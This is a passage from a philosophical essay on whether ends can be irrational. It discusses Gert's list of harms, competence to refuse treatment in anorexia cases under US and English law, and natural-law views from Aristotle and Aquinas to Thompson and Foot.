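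The distinction describes the asymmetry between oneself and others clearly but does little to explain it. Joshua Gert starts from judgements about which whole actions are rational and infers from them how strong each reason is. If a critic thinks the man who keeps his $200 *is* irrational, Gert can't refute her by saying that the children's need lacks requiring strength, because he inferred that from the judgement she rejects. Berker argues in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits* that the distinction is "not in good standing" and that attempts to motivate it with parallel definitions of the two kinds of weight fail.

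Suikkanen thinks we can explain the example without it. In the real world, he says, about 350 million children need help, not forty. Someone who had to put their needs first in every decision would hardly have a life of his own. His reasons for having one are as strong as the children's claims on him, so he can rationally spend some of his money on wine. Suikkanen adds that if there were only forty needy children in the world, we would judge the case differently.

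This shows why a man need not give away everything, but not why he may keep this particular $200, since he could give it away and still have a life of his own. His refusal would be more shocking if there were only forty needy children, but the dispute is about whether it would also be irrational.

Suikkanen has a stronger case in which helping takes almost no effort. A man on a riverbank could safely save someone from drowning by throwing a rope. He hears the person's pleas but does nothing. Suikkanen thinks we would question the man's mental health and not just call him selfish, which suggests that other people's needs can have requiring strength. Joshua Gert comes close to granting this, replying that such reasons may have some requiring strength, but much less than their justifying strength.

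Joshua Gert's account of *subjective* irrationality offers another possible reply. He calls an action subjectively irrational if it comes from a state of mind that normally makes a person more likely to do objectively irrational things, through its effect on the intentions he forms from what he sees and believes. If the man on the riverbank is so detached that he would also fail to step out of the way of a truck, something is wrong with his mind, although leaving the rope on the ground is not objectively irrational. But if he looks after himself perfectly well, this reply fails. We must then either accept that the drowning person's need has some requiring strength or say that the man is wicked rather than irrational.

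Suikkanen also asks why any reason that can require an action can also justify one, if requiring and justifying strength are independent. We can't tell an object's weight from its colour, because those properties are independent. Part of the answer is that a required action must also be allowed. If the danger of losing a leg makes it irrational to refuse a painful operation, it also makes it rational to accept the pain. We can't reason in the other direction, because an allowed action need not be required.

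### Pains people would choose to keep

Gert lists pain and the loss of pleasure among the things that a person always needs a reason to accept. In 2001, Patrick Yarnell published "The Intrinsic Goodness of Pain, Anguish, and the Loss of Pleasure". Triplett (2011) cites the article in *Justifying Morality, Part I* as one of the responses to Gert's work, and Gert answered Yarnell and two other critics in *Replies to three critics* (2001). The dispute matters here because, if pain can be good in itself, someone might rationally want it for its own sake.

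Grief is one of the best candidates for a pain that is not bad. In *But What Kind of Badness?*, Hookom uses it to argue that particular pains need not be bad even if pain as such is. Suppose a widow could take a pill that would end her grief without affecting her memory or abilities, but she refuses it because she loved her husband and he is dead. Most people would understand her refusal, and many would do the same.

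Gert can accept part of this, because his definition of a harm doesn't commit him to saying that every instance of pain is bad in itself. He can say that the widow needs a reason to go on suffering, and that she has one.

Her reason, however, is not on Gert's list. Her grief brings nobody any pleasure, ability or freedom, and it protects nobody from harm. By his definition, she has a motive but no reason, and her refusal is irrational. He could avoid this result by supposing that she finds some comfort in grieving, but we can imagine that she finds none. Goldstein (1989) holds in *Pleasure and pain* that all pain is bad in itself, but even if he is right, she may have a reason to keep hers.

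The same problem arises with the loss of pleasure. Suppose a man enjoys imagining other people's suffering, although he would never hurt anyone. He thinks this pleasure is vile and takes a drug to get rid of it, and nobody gains anything as a result. On Gert's account this is irrational, but many people would admire him for it, so Gert's list of reasons seems too short.

The list may also be too long. Suikkanen asks whether a sadist's pleasure could help make it rational for other people to hurt themselves. By Gert's definition, a woman who burns her arm to delight a watching sadist has a reason to do so. Gert can call that reason inadequate if the harm of the burn outweighs the sadist's pleasure. But his account implies that a great enough pleasure would compensate for the burn, which is hard to believe.

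Some philosophers think that the badness of pain depends on the attitude of the person who feels it. If they are right, agony may not be bad for the man who wants it, which threatens the verdict on him. Hookom finds it more plausible to say, with Kant, that pain is bad on condition that the person desires not to have it. *Pain's Evils* argues that pain is bad partly because it is both unpleasant and disliked.

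But a man can want agony beforehand and still find it just as awful when it comes. If he doesn't mind it at all, he resembles Street's Indy, who feels pain on Tuesdays without suffering from it, and it is much less clear that he is harming himself. Gert's verdict is therefore most secure for someone who seeks a pain that he will mind.

Delon's *Strangers to ourselves* makes a more sweeping challenge, drawing on Nietzsche to undermine our confidence in the attitudes that make suffering seem bad in itself. Its main target is Parfit. The challenge is less of a threat to Gert, because he appeals to what people avoid for themselves and their friends, and they do avoid suffering, whatever explains their attitude to it. But the wart case gave Gert reason to treat people's agreement about what to avoid as evidence that some harms really are worse than others. If he does, Delon's challenge applies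 to him too.

### Trivial ends and costless cruelty

Even if Gert is right about every harm on his list, his account may be too permissive, since it allows trivial ends and cruelty that does not harm the cruel person.

He can say more about eccentric lives than this suggests. Howard Hughes, lying drugged in a dark room, was damaging his body and mind, so he needed a reason for living like that, which the grass counter does not need. A life spent on something trivial can also become harmful if it leaves a person lonely or ruins her health.

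Gert's distinction between suffering a harm and missing a good causes more difficulty. Suikkanen thinks we would suspect someone of irrationality if he ignored obvious chances to benefit himself. That seems wrong about a man who skips one funny film, but more plausible about one who, for no reason, never does anything he would enjoy. Gert could count a whole life without pleasure as a loss of pleasure, but he would then have to say how many missed pleasures add up to a harm.

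Cruelty is a more serious problem for the account. Suikkanen objects that if we call a cruel act both immoral and rational, we condemn it and recommend it at the same time. Gert, however, doesn't use "rational" to recommend anything. Suikkanen thinks the word would then be useless, but a term can be useful without expressing approval, as "not guilty" is in court.

Joshua Gert gives a positive argument that immoral acts can be rational. Irrationality suggests that something has gone wrong in a person's mind, which tends to reduce his responsibility. If every seriously immoral act were irrational, we might have to excuse the people we most want to blame. Suikkanen answers that only some kinds of irrationality excuse. A gambler who fails to work out the odds is fully responsible for his stupid bet, and a cruel man who misjudges his reasons could be fully responsible too. This is a good answer,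 but it shows only that cruelty *could* be irrational without being excusable.

Suikkanen argues that wrongdoing is often irrational because it usually harms the wrongdoer, whom other people treat differently. But a torturer who feels no guilt and whom nobody will ever catch avoids this harm.

If other people's needs have a little requiring strength, as Joshua Gert may have to concede in the rope case, Bernard Gert's account becomes slightly less permissive. Vandals who smash windows for no reason might then be irrational, because they have no reason that could justify the harm they do. But most cruel people enjoy their cruelty, and their pleasure counts as a reason. Since the harm to their victims has so little requiring strength, that reason might easily be adequate. To count cruelty for pleasure as irrational, we would have to give other people's suffering much more requiring strength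 or deny that pleasure in cruelty is a reason. Either change would give up something Bernard Gert wanted to keep.

### Which ends remain irrational

Culver and Gert's account needs several changes. Whether a reason is adequate has to depend on whether it really compensates for the harm, and reasons have to include considerations such as the widow's love for her husband. With these changes, Gert can still hold that it is irrational to seek one's own suffering, disability or death for its own sake without an adequate reason. This applies to the man who wants agony, hates it while it lasts, and sees nothing in it beyond the agony itself. If Gert is right about this man, Hubin's neo-Humean view is false.

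The repaired account is less clear about the man who seeks agony because he thinks he deserves it. Gert originally said that such a man had only a motive, not a reason. But if love can be a reason to keep one's grief, even though nobody benefits, we need grounds to deny that guilt can be a reason to accept pain. Someone might argue that grief is a fitting response to a death, while agony is never a fitting response to guilt. We cannot tell from Gert's list of harms and goods whether that is true.

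## What happens when doctors and courts judge a patient's ends?

When a patient refuses life-saving treatment, lawyers and doctors usually begin by asking whether she is *competent*, meaning able to make that kind of treatment decision. Culver and Gert think this is often the wrong question. They hold that doctors may overrule a seriously irrational refusal even if the patient is competent.

### When may doctors overrule a refusal?

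Culver and Gert hold that a patient's competence depends on what she understands and appreciates, regardless of how she then decides. A patient who understood everything and then tossed a coin would still be competent. It follows that anyone competent to accept a treatment is also competent to refuse it, since both decisions require the same understanding.

The usual principle is that doctors must never overrule a competent adult for her own good. Culver and Gert test this principle on a man who wants to live but is too afraid of electroconvulsive therapy to consent to it. He understands his situation perfectly, so under the principle his doctors might have to let him die, which Culver and Gert think almost nobody would accept. In their view, doctors may treat him because he is risking death for no one's benefit. They say the same about a depressed man who wants to die.

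Culver and Gert think doctors must accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment if it is rational or only mildly irrational. Doctors may force treatment on her only if refusing would still be irrational even after counting the harm of the force itself. Culver and Gert think this happens only when she faces death or serious and permanent disability. Suppose a competent woman refuses, for no reason, a cream that would clear up an itchy rash. Her refusal is irrational, but holding her down would harm her more than the rash does.

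Doctors may not simply override a patient because she is incompetent, either. If her refusal is rational, a proxy may reverse it only when it is clear that the patient wants what the treatment would bring and refused because she misunderstood.

Culver and Gert found some support in American law as it stood in 1990. Essentially every state except Utah allowed a person to be committed to a psychiatric hospital if he had a mental disorder and was a serious and immediate danger to himself or others, whether or not he was competent. But most states that had addressed forced medication treated it as a separate matter, so doctors could not automatically medicate someone because he had been committed.

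### Standards that rise with the danger

James Drane, and later Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, proposed raising the standard of competence when more is at stake. They wanted to protect patients from disastrous refusals while keeping the principle that doctors never overrule a competent patient.

Drane's 1985 sliding scale has three levels. A patient who accepts a safe and effective treatment need only be aware of his situation and agree. If the diagnosis is doubtful or the treatment somewhat dangerous, he must understand the risks and outcomes of his options. If his decision threatens his life and seems irrational to both doctors and the public, he must also give reasons that connect the medical facts with his own values. These reasons need not be scientific, but they cannot be purely private.

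Culver and Gert object that on Drane's scale a patient's competence can change while his mind stays the same. They imagine a depressed doctor who wants to die and refuses treatment for a somewhat disabling illness. He understands the treatment as well as his own doctors do, so Drane would call him competent. When the illness becomes life-threatening, he refuses again with the same understanding and offers no reasons or only private ones. Drane would now call him incompetent, though he would easily count as competent if he accepted treatment.

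Buchanan and Brock want judgements of competence to protect a patient's well-being as well as her right to decide for herself, so they set a higher standard for competence when her choice looks bad for her. They accept that a patient may therefore be competent to consent to a low-risk, life-saving procedure but not to refuse it. Culver and Gert reply that if doctors will count a patient as competent only when she agrees with them, she has no real choice.

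Part of Buchanan and Brock's idea still holds despite this reply. A doctor should check a patient's understanding more carefully when a mistake would kill the patient, much as a pharmacist double-checks a dangerous dose. The risk gives the doctor reason to be surer that the patient meets the standard, but it doesn't require a higher standard.

Appelbaum and Grisso's four legal standards avoid the problem by not assessing the decision itself. A patient with a terrible end can therefore meet them as easily as one with a sensible end, as the depressed man does.

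Buchanan and Brock's best argument against Culver and Gert is practical. They grant that in ordinary speech "competent" describes a person, not a decision. But they fear that if the law let doctors overrule competent patients for being irrational, doctors would abuse the power. Others already call the choices of people with unusual values irrational.

Culver and Gert answer that courts could define "irrational" strictly and that the existing system also invites abuse. In *Rivers v. Katz* (1986), New York's highest court held that competent patients may refuse antipsychotic drugs. But it also approved a list of factors for assessing competence, including the absence of "any interfering pathologic motivational pressure". A doctor who strongly disagreed with a refusal could nearly always claim to have found such a pressure. Which system doctors would abuse more is an empirical question, and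 Culver and Gert give no figures.

### Anorexia and "pathological values"

Anorexia nervosa is a hard case for all these theories, because some patients understand that refusing to eat may kill them and still refuse. Psychiatrists consider the illness "egosyntonic". Evans explains in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values* that this means patients endorse their symptoms on reflection.

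Tan, Hope and colleagues interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents for *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006). The patients also filled in five questionnaires about their symptoms and took the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a structured interview that tests whether a person can understand, appreciate and reason about a treatment and express a choice.

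Most of the patients did well by the usual criteria. *Appreciating Anorexia* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 2006) summarises the results: the patients generally understood the illness and its possible consequences, reasoned about treatment without difficulty, and did not deny having a disorder. Yet some said they knew they might die and would rather die than lose their identity or feel disgusting.

According to *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the study, Tan and colleagues found no relationship between the patients' competence scores and the difficulties they described in the interviews. With only ten patients, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship, and it can't show how common such attitudes are.

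Findings on competence were more mixed in a larger study, in which Elzakkers and colleagues assessed 70 women with anorexia, who were 27 years old on average and had been ill for almost nine years. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* reports that clinicians judged 46 of the women to have full mental capacity and 24 to have diminished capacity, and that the numbers on the MacCAT-T were 43 and 25. A diagnosis of anorexia therefore doesn't settle whether a patient is competent.

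Tan and colleagues suggested that a patient's competence might depend partly on whether her values are "pathological", meaning that her illness produced them. Demian Whiting criticised the concept. Tan, Stewart and Hope replied in *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept* (2009) that a main aim of their study was to base the discussion of capacity on empirical evidence.

If a value is called pathological only because an illness caused it, that doesn't show that anything is wrong with the value. An illness might leave someone with a new love of music, which nobody would think a fault. But if a value is called pathological because it is bad to care so much about being thin, the doctor is judging what the patient wants. *The ability to value* objects that this violates value neutrality, since "it is not for clinicians to decide which values are correct".

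The same paper describes a less contentious problem, which is that many patients want very much to be thin but also want to live and avoid the worst effects of starvation. We can criticise such a patient's refusal for defeating her wish to live without deciding whether thinness is worth wanting. This criticism would not apply to a patient who had considered both wishes and would truly rather die.

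*Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* proposes considering pathological values when assessing capacity. Doctors could then classify a patient who refuses life-saving treatment as having impaired capacity, and would no longer have to choose between respecting her decision and saving her life. Culver and Gert would presumably make the same objection they make to Drane, that this relabels the patient in order to overrule her decision.

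Many psychiatrists doubt that refusing treatment for anorexia is really the patient's own choice. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* reports a questionnaire survey in which 72 per cent agreed that refusal is due to the influence of the illness and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes or personality. Only 56 per cent agreed moderately or strongly that anorexia compromises an adolescent's competence to make treatment decisions.

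On Culver and Gert's account, these refusals are not automatically irrational. Feeling disgusting is a mental pain, so a patient who refuses treatment to avoid it has a reason. To call her refusal irrational, Culver and Gert would have to show that this reason is inadequate, perhaps because treatment could relieve the feeling as well as save her life. Their list of harms does not include losing one's identity. If a patient fears this loss in itself, rather than because it would hurt or disable her, they must say that she has a motive but no reason, as they must say about the widow who refuses a pill for her grief.

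### People who want to lose a healthy limb

Some people do want a healthy limb amputated, though Culver and Gert thought it ridiculous that a man might want to lose his leg because of a wart. *Desire for amputation of a limb* (First, 2005) reports structured telephone interviews with 52 people who said they had felt this desire. Forty-seven were men, four were women and one was intersex, and their average age was about 49. None was delusional, and for all but one the desire had begun in childhood or early adolescence. Their most common reason was to correct a mismatch between their bodies and their sense of their "true" selves.

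Nine of the people who wanted a limb amputated had already had an arm or leg removed, most of them at the risk of their lives. Neither psychotherapy nor medication had changed the strength of the desire in those who had tried them. The six people who had lost the limb they wanted to lose all said they felt better than ever and no longer wanted an amputation.

Michael First called these results preliminary. The participants identified themselves as having the desire, and the study relied on telephone interviews with them, without histories from their doctors. People who regretted an amputation may have been less likely to take part, and six satisfied people can't show how often the operation would help.

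On Culver and Gert's account, these people need a reason, and relief from lifelong distress is one. It might even be an adequate reason, as stopping a cancer is, if the relief lasted and no less drastic treatment could provide it. First's study leaves both questions open. Still, Culver and Gert don't have to call the desire irrational just because it is strange, and most participants apparently wanted a body that felt like theirs rather than the loss of a limb for its own sake.

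### Unwise decisions in English law

English law largely keeps the principle that Culver and Gert want to give up. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, courts in England and Wales presume that an adult has *capacity*, the legal term for competence. An unwise decision does not by itself prove that she lacks it. Anyone who disputes her capacity must show that an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. If she lacks capacity, the court decides what is in her best interests.

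As an exception, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows doctors to treat some detained patients for a mental disorder without their consent, even if they have capacity.

In anorexia cases, much depends on whether the patient can use or weigh what she knows. *Anorexia nervosa and capacity*, a commentary by the law firm Hill Dickinson, describes a 2023 judgment about an intelligent woman the court called Beatrice. She knew she would certainly die if she kept eating so little, but Mr Justice Mostyn found that, because of her anorexia, she lacked the capacity to make decisions about nutrition and hydration.

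In a 2020 case, lawyers for another patient, AB, objected that this kind of reasoning would mean nobody with severe anorexia could ever have capacity to make decisions about its treatment, according to 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers. For years after the Act came into force, no court found in a published judgment that a patient with longstanding anorexia had capacity to refuse nutrition. A patient with bulimia, known as Q, did have capacity to refuse treatment for low potassium, although others considered her decision unwise.

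Severe anorexia may leave patients unable to weigh the danger of starving. Or judges may be inferring this inability from the refusal itself, in which case they are judging the patient's end while officially judging how she reached her decision. We can't tell which is true from the outcomes of the cases. To find out, Culver and Gert suggest asking what a patient could do to demonstrate her competence while still refusing. If the answer is "nothing", then others are objecting to the decision itself.

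A finding of incapacity does not always lead to forced treatment. Patricia, as the courts call her, is an autistic woman who has had anorexia since childhood. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Court of Protection removes barriers for anorexic woman to receive life-saving treatment* (2025), Mr Justice Moor held in 2023 that she lacked capacity to decide about medical treatment, but that tube-feeding her against her will was not in her best interests.

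Patricia's parents and aunt later asked the Court of Protection to lift his orders, and Mrs Justice Arbuthnot did so in *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia* (2025). According to the summary in *Case (Lifting of anorexia non-treatment order)*, she noted that leaving Patricia to decide whether to gain weight had not worked, and that Patricia would undoubtedly die if the orders stayed in place. Mr Justice Peel, in the same court, gave a further judgment in Patricia's case in July 2026, *Re Patricia (MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005)* (2026).

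Patricia's "will to live remains strong", according to the BBC's *Doctors can force-feed anorexic woman, court rules*. If so, she is more like the man who dreads ECT than like the depressed man who wants to die. Even a follower of Hume could say she is failing to pursue something she wants.

In another case from 2025, everyone agreed that a young woman called FF lacked capacity, but Mr Justice McKendrick decided against forcing treatment on her because it would be futile and too burdensome. Culver and Gert could accept this result too, because they count the harm that force does.

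### Harm in the definition of mental disorder

Psychiatrists have defined mental disorder partly by the harms that Culver and Gert use to define irrationality, so a diagnosis is not fully independent evidence that a patient's end is irrational. When depression explains why a man wants to die, the diagnosis seems to show that something is wrong with his desire partly because both definitions rely on the same harms.

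Under the 1987 revised third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III-R), a mental disorder had to involve distress, disability, or a significantly increased risk of death, pain, disability or an important loss of freedom. Culver and Gert's list has the same harms, plus the loss of pleasure.

Gert defended this definition but thought the manual departed from it in its treatment of sex. In *A Sex Caused Inconsistency in DSM-III-R* (1992), he argued that the manual allowed psychiatrists to classify behaviour as a paraphilia, a disorder of sexual desire, merely because it was deviant. His main example was transvestic fetishism, which could be diagnosed in a man who cross-dressed for sexual arousal even if this caused him no distress and put him at no risk. Gert recommended changing the criteria to match the general definition.

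The next edition, DSM-IV (1994), kept the list of harms in the general definition and added distress or impairment to the criteria for transvestic fetishism. DSM-5 (2013) put more weight on dysfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019) explains that DSM-5 defines a disorder as a significant disturbance that reflects a dysfunction in the processes underlying mental functioning. Disorders are only "usually associated" with significant distress or disability, so harm is no longer strictly necessary.

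Including the risk of harm in the definition lets it cover people in a manic state, who may feel wonderful and function well for a time but still be in danger. Critics answer that a risk of disorder is not yet a disorder, and they worry that psychiatrists will diagnose too many people.

Gert saw a close connection between disorder and irrationality, since both involve suffering a harm or running a greater risk of one. But he held that people can have a disorder without believing or doing anything irrational, and can act irrationally without having a disorder. For example, a woman with panic attacks may know that they are harmless and sensibly see a doctor about them. A man with no disorder may punch a wall in a temper and break his hand for no good reason.

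A disorder is a condition a person is in, while irrationality, for Gert, concerns what she does and whether she has an adequate reason for it. A depressed woman who is also dying in great pain may have an adequate reason to refuse life-prolonging treatment. Diagnosing her depression would give her doctors grounds to examine her refusal closely, but would not show that it was irrational.

### From forced treatment to irrational ends

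Culver and Gert claim that almost everyone would favour treating the depressed man against his will. Even if they are right, people can favour this without thinking his desire to die is irrational. A follower of Hume might support treatment because the man used to enjoy life and will probably be glad to be alive when his mood lifts. Someone else might think the desire irrational but oppose forced treatment because she shares Buchanan and Brock's fear of giving doctors that power.

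Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women about compulsion for *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, and they note earlier research suggesting that patients can change their minds about it in retrospect. Tan and colleagues have also found that severely ill patients' values about life and death change after recovery. It is therefore tempting to let recovered patients decide the question.

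A recovered patient has lived with both sets of values, so her opinion deserves attention. But recovery has also changed the values she uses to compare them. An atheist who enters a monastery may be glad he did, and so may a monk who leaves one, but they can't both be right about which life is better. To trust the recovered patient over her earlier self, we need a reason to think she now judges better, not just differently. Freedom from confusion might be such a reason, but the patients who reasoned well while ill were not obviously confused.

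The question also arises for real people, because some patients understand their situation, reason well about it, and would still rather die than accept treatment. But such people rarely want harm for its own sake. The patients who said they would rather die wanted to avoid feeling disgusting or losing themselves, and most of the people First studied wanted their bodies to fit their sense of who they were. Doctors and judges can decide what to do in these cases without deciding whether it is irrational to want agony for its own sake.

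## How could human nature make an end rational?

Bernard Gert offers no argument for his list of harms. Philosophers who start from human nature think they can explain what makes such things harmful. On their view, losing a leg is bad for a person partly because of how human beings live, and some ends are bad for similar reasons. They disagree about how to draw conclusions about ends from a description of human beings, and about whether any ends turn out to be rationally required or some merely rank above others.

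### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle gives an early version of Hutcheson's regress in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he argues that desire would be "empty and vain" without an ultimate end. He thought people should try to find out what that end is because knowing it would help them reach it, as seeing a target helps archers hit it.

Aristotle ranks ends by how final they are. People want flutes and money only for the sake of other things. They want honour and pleasure for their own sake, but also because they expect these to make them happy. He thinks happiness is the only thing people always choose for itself and never for the sake of anything further. His word for it, *eudaimonia*, means living well over a whole life, not just feeling cheerful.

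Aristotle admits that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude, because people disagree about what happiness is. A man may identify it with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. To say something more definite, Aristotle looks for the function of human beings, meaning their characteristic activity:

1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
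2. Human beings have a function.
3. The function must be peculiar to them, so it is not growth, which plants share, or perception, which horses and oxen share. That leaves an active life guided by reason.
4. A good member of a kind does well what any member of the kind does. A lyre-player plays the lyre, and a good one plays it well.
5. Doing something well means doing it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue.
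6. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

To support step 2, Aristotle asks whether carpenters and tanners could have functions while human beings have none, and points out that eyes, hands and feet have functions too. But carpenters have a function because people want things made of wood, and an eye has one because an animal sees with it. A human being as such does not exist to supply what others want and is not an organ of anything. Modern followers of Aristotle avoid this weakness by comparing human beings with other whole organisms.

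The argument also assumes that being a good human being is good *for* the person who is one. But a superb lyre-player may be miserable. Aristotle could reply that the cases differ because happiness consists in living well, but the six steps don't give that claim enough support.

If the argument works, we can rank ends, with excellent rational activity first. Aristotle rejects wealth as the chief good because it is only useful for getting other things, and honour because it depends too much on the people who give it. He also comes close to making excellent rational activity a required end, because he thinks everyone already wants to be happy. A miser who thinks hoarding is the way to live well is mistaken about something he himself wants. But a follower of Hume could say the same, and neither he nor Aristotle could use this criticism against a miser who didn't care whether he lived well.

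### Aquinas on natural inclinations

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, took much from Aristotle but arrived at several goods instead of one. His argument is in *The Natural Law*, question 94 of the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*:

1. Everyone who acts does so for an end, which has the character of a good.
2. So the first precept of practical reason is to do and pursue good and to avoid evil.
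3. Reason naturally grasps as good whatever human beings are naturally inclined towards, and grasps the opposites as evil.
4. So people ought to pursue the objects of their natural inclinations and avoid the opposites.

Aquinas sorts natural human inclinations into three groups. Like every other substance, human beings are inclined to stay in existence, so they ought to preserve life. Like other animals, they are inclined to mate and bring up their young. As rational beings, they are inclined to seek the truth about God and to live in society, so they ought to avoid ignorance and not offend the people they live with.

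Someone could object that people are inclined towards different things, some towards pleasure and others towards honour. Aquinas replies that reason should direct all the inclinations. A violent man therefore can't defend his violence by saying it comes naturally to him. But if reason must direct the inclinations, an inclination alone doesn't show that its object is good, and we need to know how to decide by reason which inclinations to approve.

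The depressed man refused all food because he wanted to die. Aquinas could say that the man saw something good in death, perhaps an end to misery, but that his goal went against every substance's inclination to preserve itself. Aquinas could therefore criticise the man's desire to die without finding any conflict among his desires.

This account makes some ends required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics*, Aquinas held that the precepts bind every being with a human nature, and that everyone can know them. But the detailed rules have exceptions. People should usually return what they are keeping safe for others, but not to an owner who means to use it to harm their country. People can also fail to know a rule because passion or bad habits have corrupted their reason. As an example, Aquinas cites Julius Caesar's report that the ancient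 Germans saw nothing wrong with banditry.

Not everyone has to pursue every good. Aquinas, himself a celibate friar, says elsewhere in the *Summa* that the duty to have children falls on the human community as a whole rather than on each member.

### Goods without a derivation

Aquinas seems to infer what people ought to pursue from facts about what they are inclined towards. The legal philosopher John Finnis rejects that inference and denies that Aquinas made it. Aquinas compares the precepts of natural law to the first principles of a proof, such as the principle that one cannot affirm and deny the same thing at once. Nobody proves such principles from anything more basic. On Finnis's reading, people likewise grasp without proof that certain things are worth pursuing, and their inclinations only bring these things to their attention.

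In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Finnis lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion as goods, according to the blog Lex Christianorum (2011). By "religion" he means concern with ultimate questions about the point of human existence, so an atheist can pursue it. Unlike Gert's list of goods, Finnis's omits pleasure.

Finnis says these goods are self-evident. *Self-Evidence in Finnis Reconstruction of Natural Law* (2020) explains that he does not derive them from facts or from more basic practical principles. They need not be obvious at first glance, but according to *Does Finnis Get Natural Rights for Everyone*, a person who reflects deeply enough can in principle see that they are good.

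Suppose a girl wonders how bees find their way home. She sees that the answer would be worth having, without reasoning that human beings are curious and that knowledge must therefore be good. Finnis thinks that we learn about human nature partly by noticing, in this way, which things are good for people, so an account of human nature depends on the list of goods and does not support it.

He argues that a person who seriously asserts that knowledge is not worth having must think it worthwhile to be right about this, so making the assertion conflicts with what it says. This works against someone who claims not to care about truth at all. But a sceptic might want the truth on this occasion only to win a bet, and so value it only as a means.

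Finnis does not rank the seven goods. According to the encyclopedia article *John Finnis*, he holds that nobody can measure one against another and that each can be considered the most important. A scholar may therefore rationally spend her life on knowledge, and a nurse may rationally spend hers on saving lives. But Finnis also says that people must not treat any of the seven as worthless or choose directly against it, so his account prohibits some ends, such as ignorance for its own sake.

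### What "the wolf hunts in packs" means

Other philosophers have tried to keep goodness more closely connected to nature. The American philosopher Michael Thompson gives the most careful account of how a description of a species could imply a standard. He starts from sentences found in field guides and nature documentaries, such as "the wolf hunts in packs" or "the bobcat breeds in spring". He calls the thoughts they express *natural historical judgments*, and says that they describe a *life form*, the way of living characteristic of a kind of organism.

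In *The Representation of Life*, Thompson argues that these judgments are not generalisations of a familiar sort. "The wolf hunts in packs" doesn't mean that every wolf does, because some wolves live alone. It doesn't mean that most wolves do, either. Similarly, "Mayflies breed shortly before they die" is true even though most mayflies die long before they can breed.

These judgments also combine in a way that statistics do not. If the wolf hunts in packs and the wolf has a thick winter coat, then the wolf hunts in packs and has a thick winter coat. But if 60 per cent of wolves hunted in packs and 60 per cent had thick winter coats, as few as 20 per cent might have both traits. Enough natural historical judgments about wolves could therefore add up to a true description of the wolf that no actual wolf has ever fully matched.

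"The bobcat breeds in spring" doesn't just mean that bobcats breed in spring under normal conditions, because we have to know the bobcat's life form before we can say which conditions are normal for it. If bobcats breed only at certain altitudes, for example, that is a further fact about how bobcats live. Thompson compares this with "water is a liquid", which is true at room temperature. Room temperature is normal for us, not for water, which can equally be ice or steam.

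Some of these judgments explain others. For example, a frog's heart beats in order to circulate its blood. Thompson says that here we are describing how one part of a frog's life depends on another, not attributing an intention to anyone or making a claim about how natural selection produced frogs.

His rule for evaluating an individual organism has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The S is F.
2. This S is not F.
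3. So this S is defective in that it is not F.

For example, if the wolf has four legs and this wolf has three, this wolf is defective in that respect. Thompson contrasts this with a rule for calling things odd. A white wolf is odd if most wolves are grey, but what most wolves are like has little bearing on how this one ought to be. How *the* wolf lives matters because it sets a standard for wolves, and so for this animal as the kind of thing it is.

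Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, imagines a biologist who finds a jellyfish with unusually short tentacles on a distant reef. At first she takes it for a badly deformed member of a species she knows. She then finds many similar animals on that reef and on another many miles away. She realises she has discovered a new species, and that her first specimen was healthy apart from a few broken tentacles. She had seen its body correctly but judged it by the standard for a different life form.

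Thompson thinks we rely on life forms even when we are only describing an organism. A bacterium reproduces by dividing, but a human being doesn't reproduce when one of their cells divides in much the same way. We can't tell which division is reproduction by looking at the dividing cell alone. If he is right, we already use the idea of a life form to describe living things and don't introduce it just to evaluate them.

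However, Thompson's rule counts too many things as defects. If the blue tit has a blue patch on its head, a tit without one would be defective, even if the patch did nothing for it. Philippa Foot therefore counts only features that play a part in the life of the species. Levy (2009) explains that for an animal this means a part in self-maintenance and reproduction. A peacock's tail attracts females, so a peacock with a poor tail is defective.

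### From an oak to a broken promise

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot argues that we judge human wills the same way we judge the roots of trees. According to Lott's *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* (2018), she first planned to call the book *The Grammar of Goodness*, and by "grammar" she meant the logical connections among such judgments. She claims only that "good" works the same way in both cases, not that people are much like trees.

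The oak has deep roots, which hold it up and draw in water. An oak with shallow roots is defective, even if it grows in a sheltered valley where no storm will knock it over. Levy makes a similar point about a slow deer, which is defective even on a day when a faster deer runs into a trap. Whether shallow roots or slowness is a defect depends on the part that roots or speed play in the life of the species, not on how things turn out for one individual.

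Wolves hunt in packs. A wolf that eats what the pack has killed but never joins the hunt is defective, although it may be better fed than the others. So an animal can be defective because it fails to do something that other members of its group depend on. Foot says the same of a honeybee that finds nectar but does not dance to show the other bees where it is.

Human beings also depend on one another, and they often need someone to act when they can neither force nor watch him. They can arrange this through promises. Foot calls promise-keeping an "Aristotelian necessity", Elizabeth Anscombe's term for something that is necessary because a good depends on it. According to Schwartz's *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation* (2017), Foot defines natural goodness in general by this idea.

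Her example is the nineteenth-century Russian anthropologist Nikolai Miklukho-Maklay, who had promised a servant never to photograph him. One day the servant fell asleep. Maklay wanted a picture and could have taken one without the man ever knowing, but he kept his promise. Suppose he had broken it. Foot's reasoning would then run:

1. Human beings need to be able to rely on one another's promises, because much of what is good in their lives depends on it.
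2. So a human being whose will is in good order treats having made a promise as a reason to keep it.
3. Maklay treats his promise as no reason at all, once he is sure that the servant won't find out.
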